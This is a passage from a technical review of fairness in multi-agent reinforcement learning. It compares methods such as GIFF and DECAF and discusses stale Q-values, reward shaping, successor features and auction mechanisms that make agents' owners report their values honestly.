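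They compared the three in five small simulations. In the simplest, a biased decision-maker chooses which of five agents gets a resource and gains more from choosing some agents than others. Two use the job task, one in the form described above and one on a grid where agents must walk to the job. In Plant, five agents collect different combinations of resources. In Matthew, ten agents chase resources that make them bigger and faster, so an early lead tends to grow.

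The table shows the total, with the variance in brackets. Kumar and Yeoh chose β for each method by maximising 0.1 times the total minus 0.9 times the variance.

| Simulation | Joint | Split | Fairness-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decision-maker | 58.3 (0.0007) | 63.7 (0.0033) | 63.4 (0.0022) |
| Job | 96.3 (4.4) | 95.8 (2.5) | 96.0 (1.5) |
| Job on a grid | 88.4 (25.1) | 88.6 (13.4) | 61.7 (4.6) |
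| Plant | 101.7 (6.3) | 99.4 (6.8) | 94.9 (5.0) |
| Matthew | 140.0 (27.0) | 108.1 (1.3) | 85.5 (5.2) |

Which method is better depends on how much a coordinator cares about variance. By the score used to select β, fairness-only training comes first in both job tasks and in Plant, while split training comes first in the other two. But that score weights variance heavily. Few coordinators would prefer fairness-only training in the grid version of the job task, where it wins on this score even though its total is 30 per cent below that of split training and its worst-off agent gets 13.1 instead of 18.1.

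The comparison is clearer in Matthew. With β at 0.5 for both methods, fairness-only training produces a total 21 per cent lower than split training, with four times the variance. Its worst-off agent gets 5.1, compared with 8.9 under split training. Kumar and Yeoh suspect that a strong emphasis on fairness led the agents into situations that their fixed Q-values did not cover.

Joint and split training performed similarly across the full range of weights. Kumar and Yeoh recommend split training in general, joint training when the coordinator knows the desired trade-off in advance, and fairness-only training when the utility function is a black box. Split training is also flexible: in Matthew, three models trained at widely spaced values of β were enough to reproduce almost the whole range of trade-offs.

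All three methods easily beat two earlier ones, FEN and SOTO, in most of the simulations. This comparison is less informative because FEN and SOTO train agents that act independently, and Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them to work with an arbitrator.

### Does GIFF need a learned fairness term?

Split and fairness-only training both learn a fairness network and differ mainly in whether the ordinary Q-values can change during that training. Comparing them shows that keeping the Q-values fixed made results negligibly worse in the basic job task and substantially worse in Matthew.

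GIFF also keeps the Q-values fixed, but it calculates the effect on fairness instead of learning it. DECAF's experiments don't include GIFF, so they don't show whether this calculation is good enough. A learned network may have an advantage in a game like Matthew, where helping a small agent early can prevent a large gap later. GIFF would account for that later benefit only as far as the small agent's existing Q-values reflect it.

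The two lines of work overlap only on the basic job task. DECAF's methods earned about 96 in total there, and their worst-off agents earned 21.8 to 22.7 out of an ideal 24. Kumar and Yeoh describe GIFF's best results on the task as near-optimal too, so learning fairness directly brought no obvious benefit.

Training agents to be fair can even do worse. When Kumar and Yeoh trained DECAF on α-fairness instead of variance, some of its models performed poorly in the job tasks. They had divided the fairness reward equally among the agents, so an agent that gave up the job got no extra credit for it. GIFF's correction term accounts for that sacrifice directly.

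### Tuning still takes work

GIFF needs no training, but somebody has to choose β, δ and the fairness measure. Kumar and Yeoh chose β and δ by running the system with many settings and comparing the results. This is quick in a small simulation. A DECAF episode took 2 to 5 seconds on a 2019 laptop, so if GIFF's episodes take about as long, testing 100 settings five times each would take 17 to 42 minutes. Training one DECAF model for one value of β took 30 minutes to 2 hours.

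Outside a simulation, a taxi company would have to try poor settings on real drivers, and a homelessness service might wait years to learn who had returned. Both could test settings on historical records first, as Kumar and Yeoh did, but would then depend on the records and the model being right. A setting may also stop working when the size of the group, the units or the length of the task changes.

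The published results also benefit from hindsight. In the homelessness experiment, Kumar and Yeoh ran each value of β on the full set of households and reported the benefit available for each level of loss. A real service would have to choose β before the households arrived. A more realistic test would be to choose β using the first few years of records and measure the results on the rest.

### Who has tested it

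Nearly all of this evidence comes from one research group at Washington University in St. Louis. Simple Incentives, the homelessness work, GIFF and DECAF are all chapters of a doctoral thesis, Kumar (2025), *Towards Fair Sequential Resource Allocation*. The group designed the methods, adapted the rival methods and built most of the smaller simulations. A group that knows its own method well can easily tune it better than the alternatives, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

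As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a test of GIFF. Nguyen, Pham, Le and colleagues (2026) report that they reduced inequity between agents without lowering the total reward, but their method acts during training, so their result does not show whether adjusting fixed Q-values is enough. Kumar and Yeoh have released the code for both GIFF and DECAF, so another group could run GIFF in Matthew with the same fixed Q-values that fairness-only training uses and see how much the learned fairness network adds.

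## When do values learned earlier stop being a reliable guide?

GIFF starts from Q-values that the agents learned before anyone intervened, and its proofs rely on those values being accurate. But each value is accurate only if the agent returns to its usual policy after the current action and everyone else behaves as they did during training. A coordinator breaks the first condition by steering an agent more than once, and the second by steering several agents together. A Q-value is stale when it no longer predicts returns because someone's behaviour has changed since it was learned. The loss is easiest to measure for a single agent, where only its own return is affected.

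### One changed decision and a lasting bonus

In the three-cell corridor, the agent's Q-value was 0.976 for stepping right and 0.792 for stepping left. A bonus of 0.2 for stepping left on a single decision exceeds this action gap of about 0.18, so the agent steps left. The old Q-values still give the correct loss from this detour, about 0.18, because the 0.792 already includes the agent turning round and heading right as usual.

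If the coordinator leaves the bonus in place, the agent steps left, walks back to the middle, gets the same bonus and steps left again. It never reaches the right-hand cell, so its return falls from 0.976 to zero. Each detour still reduces the return by only about 0.18, but the agent now makes one every time it reaches the middle, and the discounted losses add up to 0.976.

### How much a lasting bonus can cost

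The loss has a limit if the Q-values are exact and nothing else changes. Let *a* be the agent's usual action in situation *s*, and let *V*(*s*) be the return from following the usual policy from there, so that *V*(*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*). The coordinator adds a bonus *b*, always between 0 and *c*, and the agent picks the action *a*′ with the highest sum. Therefore

$$Q(s,a') + b(s,a') \ge Q(s,a) + b(s,a).$$

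The bonus on the left is at most *c* and the one on the right is at least 0, so

$$Q(s,a') \ge V(s) - c.$$

One steered choice, followed by normal behaviour, costs at most *c*. Steering the next choice as well costs at most another *c*, discounted by γ because it comes one step later. If the steering never ends, the total loss is at most

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

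With *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 10. If the coordinator steers only three decisions in a row, the agent loses at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

The same limit follows from a theorem about inaccurate values. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) prove in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent acting greedily on values that are wrong by up to ε loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with the policy those values describe. Subtracting *c*/2 from every bonus changes none of the agent's choices and leaves adjustments between −*c*/2 and *c*/2. If we treat these adjustments as errors, ε is *c*/2 and the maximum loss is *c*/(1 − γ). The limit depends only on the spread of the adjustments, so a scheme with penalties of up to 2 and bonuses of up to 1 has a *c* of 3.

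No smaller limit would hold in every case. Suppose an agent can choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0 at each step, with γ = 0.9. The first action has a Q-value of 10. The second has a Q-value of 9, because the agent expects to go back to earning 1 afterwards. A lasting bonus of 1 on the second action creates a tie. If the agent breaks ties in favour of that action, it never earns anything and so loses all 10.

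That agent could never have earned more than 10, so a *c* of 1 guarantees nothing in its case. A *c* of 0.1 would guarantee that it kept at least nine-tenths of its return. Small lasting bonuses are therefore much safer than large ones, but they only change decisions where the agent was nearly indifferent.

The limit applies to each agent when agents choose for themselves. When an arbitrator assigns their actions, the limit applies to the total, so in any one round the sum of the Q-values falls by no more than the bonuses on the assignments it makes. For example, when an arbitrator gave B a bonus of just over 1 for using the charger, A lost a charge worth 4 although its own values hadn't changed, and the sum fell from 4 to 3.

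### Two roads and a toll that nobody learns from

The limit no longer holds once other agents also change their behaviour. Pigou's two roads are an example, where the goal is to lower average travel time. Selfish drivers all take the narrow road, whose travel time equals the share of traffic using it, so it takes 1 unit, the same as the wide road. Every driver therefore assigns both roads a travel time of 1, and both values are correct.

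Suppose the operator freezes these values and charges everyone the same toll on the narrow road. Each driver compares 1 plus the toll on the narrow road with 1 on the wide road, so they all take the wide road. The average travel time is still 1, even though the narrow road is now empty and a driver could cross it in almost no time. The drivers' value for the narrow road is out of date because they learned it when everyone was using that road.

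When a share *x* of drivers takes the narrow road, the average travel time is 1 − *x* + *x*², which is lowest, at 0.75, when drivers split evenly between the roads. Drivers who are still learning can reach this split under a fixed toll of 0.5, because they switch roads until *x* + 0.5 = 1. The table compares the two kinds of driver, and its travel times exclude the toll.

| Toll on the narrow road | Share using it, frozen values | Average time | Share using it, after learning | Average time |
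|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 1 | All | 1 |
| 0.25 | None | 1 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | None | 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | None | 1 | 25% | 0.81 |
| 1 | None | 1 | None | 1 |

When the drivers' values are frozen, no uniform toll works. A subsidy also fails, because it puts everyone back on the narrow road. In practice, the drivers' estimates would differ slightly, so a very small toll might split them between the roads. But the split would depend on the errors in their estimates, so the coordinator would need luck to get half on each road.

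The coordinator can produce the split in three other ways, the first of which is **individual incentives**. A small toll on only half the drivers sends that half to the wide road. If the two halves swap places each day, every driver averages 0.75 over two days, so they share the benefit equally. Frozen values even help here, because the drivers respond the same way every day.

An **arbitrator** can also assign half the drivers to each road, but it can't identify that split from the Q-values alone. Every driver values both roads at 1, so every split has the same total value. Someone has to specify that the narrow road should carry half the traffic.

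**Random choice** works without any central assignment. If 100 drivers each toss a coin, the average time is 0.7525, slightly above the best possible because the split is rarely exactly even. Drivers could get the same effect with a softmax policy, which chooses each action with a probability that rises with its Q-value. Since the two frozen values are equal, each road would get about half the drivers, and a toll would make the split uneven.

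All three remedies require the coordinator to know that half is the right share. *Reward-Rate Congestion Games and Replicator—Dinkelbach Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Srivastava and Gupta, 2026) shows how to calculate that share from the relationship between traffic and travel time. Its correction holds each agent responsible for the time it adds to the group's total. If the *k*th of 100 drivers joins the narrow road, total time there rises from (*k* − 1)²/100 to *k*²/100, so that driver adds (2*k* − 1)/100. The 50th driver adds 0.99, less than the 1 unit on the wide road, and the 51st adds 1.01. The arbitrator should therefore stop at 50. This calculation needs a model of congestion, whereas one attraction of zero-training steering was that the arbitrator didn't need a model of the environment.

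Garrido-Merchán's condition for treating other agents as part of the environment is that their policies stay fixed. Freezing the drivers' values is not enough to meet this condition, because a coordinator can change what every driver does without changing anything they have learned.

### How a stale forecast can distort fairness

Stale values cause a different problem for GIFF, because it also uses them to measure fairness. Suppose vehicles A and B share a charger that gives a reward of 1 per step to whichever uses it, γ is 0.9, and the arbitrator has always broken ties in favour of A. A's learned values are 10 for charging now and 9 for passing, since under that rule it would get the charger back in the next step. B's are 1 for charging now and 0 for passing, since it would never get the charger again.

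Both vehicles have an action gap of 1, which is correct for a single decision. But GIFF calculates the fairness gain by adding the whole Q-value to each vehicle's payoff record. With both records at 20 and negative variance as the fairness measure, without the correction term, the surrogate is −25 if A charges and −20.5 if B does. B therefore gets the charger at any fairness weight above zero.

B then keeps the charger for five steps, until it is 5 units ahead. After that the vehicles alternate, and B stays 4 or 5 units ahead while the values stay frozen. A's values, learned before the intervention, predict a long run of charges that A will no longer get, and GIFF is correcting for those charges. If the vehicles relearned their values under alternation, each would value charging now at about 5.3 and waiting one step at about 4.7. GIFF would then keep their records within 1 unit of each other.

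An error like this doesn't show up in the agents' own choices. A and B both prefer charging to passing, whichever set of values they use, so a coordinator who checked only whether the agents ranked their options correctly would miss it.

### Adding up values that agents learned separately

Learned values can lead an arbitrator to a poor choice even before it adds a bonus. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studied a single agent made up of several subagents, each with its own reward function. The subagents send their Q-values for every action to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. The paper found that this gives the best overall policy if the subagents learn with the Sarsa algorithm, but not if they use the better-known Q-learning.

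The algorithms differ in how they estimate what happens after the current action:

- Q-learning uses the reward plus γ times the value of the *best* next action for the subagent.
- Sarsa uses the reward plus γ times the value of the next action that the system *actually takes*.

Q-learning gives each subagent values that would be right if it were in charge from the next step onwards. The arbitrator adds these values together, although the subagents cannot all be in charge at once.

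*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how summing subagents' values can make a system wait forever. Suppose the system can pursue goal 1, pursue goal 2 or wait, and reaching either goal ends the task. Each goal is worth 1 to one of two subagents and nothing to the other, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Pursuing either goal has a summed value of 1. But each subagent values waiting at 0.9, because its estimate assumes the system will pursue that subagent's goal next, so waiting has a summed value of 1.8. The system therefore waits, faces the same values at the next step, and never earns anything.

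This happens whenever both goals are worth 1 and γ is above 0.5. Laroche and colleagues call this situation an attractor and describe another in a maze. A character stands against a wall, with a fruit the same distance away in each of the other three directions. The summed value of walking into the wall is 3γ², while that of moving towards any fruit is γ + 2γ³. At γ = 0.9 these are 2.43 and 2.36, so the character keeps walking into the wall.

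They suggest that each subagent should learn the value of the arbitrator's policy. If the arbitrator would pursue goal 1 after waiting, the second subagent then values waiting at 0. The total value of waiting falls to 0.9, so the system pursues a goal straight away.

Attractors are less of a threat in many allocation problems. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot occur if every subagent values wasting a turn no more than any other action, and they give resource scheduling as an example. The sum can still be inaccurate, though. Suppose A and B compete for a charger that will serve only one of them tonight, but both learned their values as if they could have the charger whenever they wanted. With γ at 0.9, A values charging at 4 and waiting at 3.6, while B values them at 3 and 2.7.

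Whichever vehicle loses won't charge at all, so the true total is 4 if A charges and 3 if B does. To the coordinator, however, the totals appear to be 4 + 2.7 = 6.7 and 3 + 3.6 = 6.6. A bonus of just over 0.1 would give the charger to B, which would lower the total by 1 rather than the 0.1 the coordinator expected.

Kumar and Yeoh define their Q-values as averages over the policies that all the agents follow, which avoids this mistake as long as the agents learned under the arbitrator. Even then, the values describe the arbitrator's policy without a bonus. A lasting bonus changes that policy, so values learned with Sarsa also go out of date unless the agents keep learning.

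### Options the agents have hardly tried

A coordinator usually steers agents towards actions they would not have chosen, which are often the actions they know least about. Suppose an agent has ten actions and chooses at random on 5 per cent of its steps. In 1,000 visits to the same situation, it makes about 50 random choices, so it tries an action it never prefers only about five times.

Suppose the action is really worth 4, the agent's initial estimate was 0, and each trial moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 4. After five trials, the estimate is 1.64. If the agent's preferred action is worth 5, the apparent action gap is 3.36, while the true gap is 1. A coordinator would need to offer a bonus more than three times what the real sacrifice justifies, and an arbitrator comparing totals might reject a worthwhile change.

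Greedy learners tend to correct overestimates, because they choose the overrated action and get less reward than expected. They have much less chance to correct an underestimate, because they avoid the action. But overestimates can survive in situations that the agents rarely reached during training, and steering may take the agents into those situations. Kumar and Yeoh suspected this had happened in the game Matthew, where DECAF's fairness-only training performed poorly with fixed Q-values.

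Errors in the learned values also raise the limit on the loss. If every value is within ε of the truth, the limit becomes (*c* + 2ε)/(1 − γ). With *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.5 doubles the limit from 10 to 20. The error must stay within ε for every action in every situation, including actions the agent has hardly tried.

Testing whether the agents choose well without a bonus isn't enough. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) compared four learned value functions on a small grid where the agent's steps sometimes slipped sideways. They varied the penalty for each step and the chance of slipping, then measured the average error in the Q-values and how often the agent chose the best action.

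| Value function | Average error in Q-values | States with the best action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on varied step costs and slipping | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Same training, but no explicit model of slipping | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Trained on varied step costs only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Trained on varied slipping only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The value function with the largest errors chose the second-best set of actions. As Nikulski and colleagues point out, Q-values can be wrong and still rank the best action first. That is enough for an agent acting alone, but a bonus must exceed the gap between two actions' values to change the agent's choice, so the size of the gap matters as well as the order. Suppose two actions are really worth 5 and 4, but an agent values them at 5 and 4.9. It chooses correctly without a bonus, but a bonus of 0.2 for the second action makes it switch and lose 1.

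### Values in different units

Adding Q-values from different agents makes sense only if the agents measure value on the same scale. In earlier examples, GIFF's thresholds moved when every agent's payoffs became ten times larger. The problem is worse if only one agent's payoffs change. If B's designer had multiplied its rewards by 10, B would value the charger at 30, while A would value it at 4. B would behave as before when acting alone, but it would win every contest of this kind.

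*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) tested this with a simulated rabbit that had to find food and avoid a wolf. A separate module learned each task, and the rabbit chose the action with the highest Q-value summed across the modules. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, the rabbit's score for finding food and avoiding wolves settled at a lower level. Both modules used Sarsa, so the algorithm that worked for Russell and Zimdars did not protect against mismatched reward scales.

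Simpkins and Isbell's own method, Arbi-Q, showed no such loss. Its arbitrator learns which module to follow in each situation, using a separate reward for the rabbit's overall success, instead of adding Q-values. The modules can stay frozen, but the arbitrator has to train, and someone has to write the overall reward. Arbi-Q also picks one module's preferred action at a time, which suits a single rabbit better than a fleet of vehicles that each need an assignment.

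No rule for combining preferences avoids every difficulty of this kind. Simpkins and Isbell describe an earlier proof based on Arrow's theorem, a result about voting. The proof covers rules that work for any set of modules, respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant alternatives. With three or more actions, any such rule either can be affected by rescaling one module's values or lets one module determine every choice. Rescaling can affect an arbitrator that sums Q-values, so the modules' values must be in comparable units from the start.

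It is better to measure every agent's reward in a common unit before training, such as money or minutes of delay, than to rescale each agent's values to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling discards information that the arbitrator needs. A's 4 and B's 3 would both become 1, even though A gains more from charging.

The agents' discount factors have to match too. Suppose a job gives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely. An agent trained with γ = 0.9 values it at 10, and one trained with γ = 0.99 values it at 100. The second agent would outbid the first ten to one, even though both would receive the same reward at every step.

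### Why potential-based shaping cannot steer

Some changes to an agent's reward have such predictable effects that nobody needs to relearn anything. The best known is potential-based shaping, which designers use to speed up training. The designer gives every situation a number, its potential Φ, and adds a reward for each move from *s* to *s*′ of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The extra rewards cancel out over time. A move into a situation adds γΦ(*s*′), and the move out of it subtracts Φ(*s*′) one step later, which discounting turns into the same amount. Whatever route the agent takes, the whole series adds up to −Φ of the starting point. (The potential has to be zero wherever the task ends.)

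If the middle cell of the corridor has a potential of 1, the value of stepping right falls from 0.976 to −0.024 and the value of stepping left falls from 0.792 to −0.208, so the gap between them is still about 0.18. An operator who knows the potential could subtract 1 from both stored values, but this wouldn't change the agent's behavior.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping never changes an agent's optimal policy, and that any other added reward for moving between situations can change it in some environment. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi extended both results to several agents in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014). They showed that potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium, while other added rewards may not.

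Shaping cannot steer agents with fixed values, for the same reason that it is safe. Wiewiora (2003) shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with Φ(*s*) added to the Q-value of every action in situation *s*. Adding the same number to every action never changes which one is best, so to steer an agent, the coordinator must favour some actions over others in the same situation.

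Shaping can still affect agents while they learn, because it changes what they try first. In a game with several equilibria, such as the stag hunt, their early choices may determine which one they reach. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that a fixed potential may lead learners to a less desirable equilibrium.

Shaping can also affect an arbitrator that receives the trained values. It shifts all of an agent's options by the same amount, so it doesn't change how joint actions rank by an ordinary sum of Q-values. But GIFF's fairness gains depend on the size of each value. In the original charger example, B valued charging at 3 and passing at 0. If B had trained with a shaping potential of −2, it would have reported 5 and 2. Under negative variance, the fairness gain from charging instead of passing would then have dropped from 9.75 to 6.75, even though B's situation was the same. A coordinator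 who uses GIFF should therefore remove any shaping from the Q-values first.

### Re-pricing behaviour with successor features

A lasting toll *should* change behaviour, so a coordinator needs to calculate its full effect. An ordinary Q-value doesn't allow this, because it combines all of an action's future consequences into one number. Barreto and colleagues' successor features keep those consequences separate.

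The method describes each step by a list of features φ, such as deliveries made and toll roads used, and a list of prices **w**. The reward is φ · **w**, the sum of each feature multiplied by its price. The successor features ψ(*s*, *a*) are the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent expects if it takes action *a* and then follows its policy. The Q-value is then

$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)\cdot \mathbf{w}.$$

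If only the prices change, the agent multiplies the same ψ by the new **w**. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a business that makes several goods on a stable production line while the goods' market prices keep changing.

Suppose a delivery van can start its shift in the north or the south:

| | Expected deliveries | Expected toll crossings | Value with no toll | Value with a toll of 0.5 |
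|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| South | 7 | 1 | 7 | 6.5 |

Without a toll, the van goes north. A toll of 0.5 on every crossing makes the south better, and the van can calculate this without further learning. A coordinator with only the Q-values of 8 and 7 could not determine how many crossings lay ahead. If it deducted a single toll from the northern route, that route would still be worth 7.5, and the van would wrongly go north.

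The new values still assume that the van follows its old policy for the rest of the shift, but a better response to the toll might change several later decisions too. Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing the successor features of several policies. The agent recalculates their values for the new reward and takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy if the values are exact. But as *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, successor features cannot directly produce the best policy for an arbitrary new reward.

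The same paper notes that someone also has to choose the features in advance. If nobody counted toll crossings during training, the van can't give them a new weight later. Successor features are therefore an option only for a coordinator who can influence the agents' training or who inherits agents that already have them.

Successor features don't solve the two-road problem either. Each driver could store travel time and toll crossings separately and account for the new toll correctly. But the expected time on the narrow road would still be 1, because the drivers learned it when everyone was there, so they would all move to the wide road, just as before. Successor features allow prices to change, but they assume that the environment, which for each driver includes the other drivers, still responds to the agent's actions in the same way.

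Nikulski and colleagues relax this assumption. Their robust successor features represent the environment's response with a second list of numbers, which can also change after training. This is the version that learned from varied step costs and slipping in the grid experiment, where it chose the best action 93.6 per cent of the time. The agents received the true step costs and slip probabilities for each test, so they had to generalise to new conditions but not detect them.

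The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than that result suggests. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the worst possible loss is 20. If the reward stays the same but the probabilities of what happens next shift by a total of 0.01, Nikulski and colleagues' limit on the loss can reach 20. The limit grows quickly because a small error in predicting each step affects every later step. A coordinator using the method on a group of agents would also have to supply the new conditions, which means predicting how every agent will respond before the intervention begins.

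## Will self-interested agents report their values honestly and accept the result?

Kumar and Yeoh describe agents that "bid" for actions and an arbitrator that provides "incentives". But the incentive in GIFF is a number in the arbitrator's sum, not a payment, and the arbitrator imposes the result. They put fairness in the arbitrator because they thought it unreasonable to expect agents with competing objectives to care about it. Those agents also have no obvious reason to report their values honestly, or to accept the result when another agent gets the resource.

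A vehicle with fixed Q-values can't adjust them strategically, but its owner can change the numbers before sending them. Reading the Q-values directly from the network wouldn't guarantee honest reports, because the owner could have trained the vehicle on inflated rewards.

### Lying is free in GIFF

In the charger example without any fairness weight, charging is worth 4 to A and 3 to B. If B's owner reports 5, B gets the charger and gains 3, while the total value falls from 4 to 3. A's owner can respond by reporting 6. Since exaggerating carries no penalty, both owners will eventually send the largest number the arbitrator accepts, and their reports will no longer show who needs the charger more.

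A second-price auction removes the gain from lying by charging the winner the other vehicle's report:

- If both owners are honest, A wins, pays 3 and keeps a surplus of 1.
- If B's owner reports 5, B wins but pays 4 for a charge worth 3, so it loses 1.
- If A's owner reports 3.5 to save money, A still pays 3. If the owner reports 2, A loses the charger and its surplus.

An owner's report affects whether their vehicle wins but not the price they pay. Garrido-Merchán calls this separation the central device of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. The separation makes honest reporting a dominant strategy, provided owners measure money and Q-values in the same units.

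An honest bid in such an auction is a Q-value. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) attributes this link to Chang and colleagues (2020) and notes that it holds for myopic agents, which consider only the current transaction.

When there are several resources, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism applies the same idea. It chooses the allocation with the highest total and charges each agent for what its presence costs the others:

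$$p_i = \text{best total for the others without } i \;-\; \text{their total in the chosen allocation}.$$

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three bidders and two items, which could be a morning and an evening slot at a charger. The first bidder values the morning slot at 6, the second values the evening slot at 5, and the third values the pair at 9 but has no use for one slot alone. The best allocation gives the first two bidders a slot each, for a total of 11. Without the first bidder, the others would get a total of 9 instead of 5, so the first bidder pays the difference of 4. By the same calculation, the second pays 3.

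Each winner keeps a surplus of 2, which equals the amount it adds to the total. Garrido-Merchán points out that the difference reward, which researchers use to train cooperative agents, has the same formula.

VCG removes the incentive to lie for a bidder acting alone, but not for bidders who coordinate. If the first two bidders belong to the same company and both report 9, neither appears to make the others worse off, so neither pays anything. This matters for charging networks because one company may own many of the vehicles.

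### Which fairness measures allow honest payments?

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest report that would still have won. This amount, the critical payment, can also make honesty a dominant strategy when the arbitrator ranks agents by GIFF's adjusted values. By Myerson's lemma, when each agent has one private value and either gets the resource or doesn't, payments can do this only if raising a report never makes an agent lose the resource.

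If raising a report can turn a win into a loss, no price makes honest reporting best for every agent. Suppose a report of 4 wins and a report of 8 loses, with the other reports unchanged and losers paying nothing. The price of winning at 4 can't exceed 4, or an honest agent with a value of 4 would rather lose. But then an agent with a value of 8 gains at least 4 by reporting 4 instead of 8.

Whether GIFF meets the condition depends on the fairness measure. The calculations below leave out the correction term (δ = 0), because it makes each agent's score depend on the others' reports as well. With log fairness (α = 1), if A reports *q*, its score for charging is

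$$(1-\beta)\,q + \beta \log\frac{10+q}{10}.$$

Both terms rise with *q*, so log fairness passes the test. The generalised Gini function and maximin pass too, because they never fall when somebody receives more.

With negative variance, A's score is

$$(1-5\beta)\,q - \frac{\beta}{4}\,q^2.$$

When β is 0.2 or higher, this falls with every extra unit A reports. At lower weights, it rises and then falls. The table shows A's score under both measures.

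| A's report | Log fairness, β = 0.8 | Negative variance, β = 0.15 | Negative variance, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 6 | 1.58 | 0.15 | −3.75 |
| 8 | 2.07 | −0.40 | −6.00 |

Suppose B is away, β is 0.15 and a charge is worth 8 to A. If A reports 8, its score is negative and the arbitrator leaves the charger idle, but A gets the charger if it reports 4. By Myerson's lemma, no payment can remove this incentive to underreport.

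At β = 0.25, A's score is negative for every positive report. If the charger can stand idle, A never gets it and has nothing to gain by reporting a different positive value. But A can again gain by misreporting if the arbitrator must assign it a charger. Suppose A must use either a fast charger worth 4 or a slow one worth 1. The slow one has the higher score (−0.31 against −2), so the arbitrator assigns it to A if A's owner reports honestly. If the owner claims that the fast charger is worth only 0.5, the fast charger's score becomes −0.14 and A gets that one instead.

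The version of GIFF without penalties would fix A's score, because only the rising term (1 − β)*q* would remain.

Log fairness is compatible with payments that make honest reporting optimal, but these payments can undo much of the fairness. At β = 0.8, B wins with a score of 1.33 and would have won with any report above 2.29, so it pays 2.29 for a charge worth 3 and gains only 0.71. The coordinator could refund some of the money, but the refund must not depend on B's report, so B would have to receive it even when it lost.

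### Gaining by looking poor

Critical payments make honesty the best choice in a single round. Over several rounds, agents have another reason to lie under GIFF, because a lower payoff record raises an agent's score. If the record relies on what owners report receiving, owners can understate the amount. A ridesharing dispatcher avoids this by counting trips itself, but a driver can still keep the count low by losing rounds on purpose.

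Suppose A and B both start with a record of 2, and the arbitrator uses log fairness with β = 0.8 and critical payments. A charge is worth 1.1 to A and 1 to B in the first round, and 4 to each in the second. B's owner always reports honestly.

| | A's owner is honest | A's owner reports 0.5 in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | A wins and pays 1 | B wins |
| Records before round two (A, B) | 3.1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
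| Round two | B wins | A wins and pays 3.41 |
| A's surplus over both rounds | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Agent A gives up a surplus of 0.10 in the first round to gain 0.59 in the second. No lie would have increased its surplus in either round considered alone.

Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, study a similar problem, with total value as the goal. Their planner gives one item per round to one of several agents while staying within long-term budgets for resources such as energy. It sets a shadow price on each budget, which rises as the budget runs down. From each agent's reported value, it subtracts the cost, at these prices, of the resources that agent would use. The agent with the highest result wins the item and pays its own resource cost plus the second-highest result, so honest reporting is best within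 a round. But an agent can report a lower value now to make later prices more favourable.

Dai and colleagues add two defences. The planner freezes its shadow prices for a block of rounds, so an agent must keep lying for a long time to move them. It also occasionally offers the item to a random agent at a random price, and sells if the agent's report is at least that high. A false report can then make the agent miss an item priced below its true value or buy one priced above it. Dai and colleagues prove that this produces an equilibrium with nearly honest reports in most rounds, if the agents value immediate rewards more than later ones.

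The mechanism was tested on agents that used Q-learning to discover profitable lies over 1,000 repetitions of a 1,000-round game. In the basic setting, the planner achieved 85.0 per cent of the best possible total, compared with 67.8 per cent for the better of two methods without payments. The rank correlation between true values and reports was 0.754, compared with 0.058 without payments.

A second setting, in which one agent draws on one budget and all the others share another, made it easier to manipulate future prices. The results show how much each part of the mechanism contributes:

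| | Share of best possible total | Correlation between values and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Better method without payments | 82.0% | 0.037 |
| Payments only | 92.6% | 0.304 |
| Payments and frozen prices | 90.7% | 0.320 |
| Payments, frozen prices and random offers | 89.3% | 0.341 |

Payments produced most of the improvement. The other two defences made reports slightly more honest but lowered the total, because frozen prices react slowly and random offers sometimes waste the item. Even with all three defences, agents' reports were only loosely related to their true values. A coordinator who cares only about the total might reasonably use payments alone.

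An arbitrator using GIFF could likewise freeze the payoff record, updating it only once a week. A driver would then have to lose on purpose for longer before gaining anything. But Dai and colleagues' proof covers shadow prices, not payoff records, so it doesn't guarantee honesty here.

### Mechanisms that learn the allocation rule

An arbitrator that learns whom to serve can easily learn a rule that rewards agents for lying. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) prevent this through the design of the neural network. Tasks arrive one at a time, and their owners report each task's value, duration and resource needs. The provider must accept or reject each task immediately, without knowing what will arrive later. It compares its Q-values for accepting and rejecting, which estimate the total value of the tasks it will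 complete.

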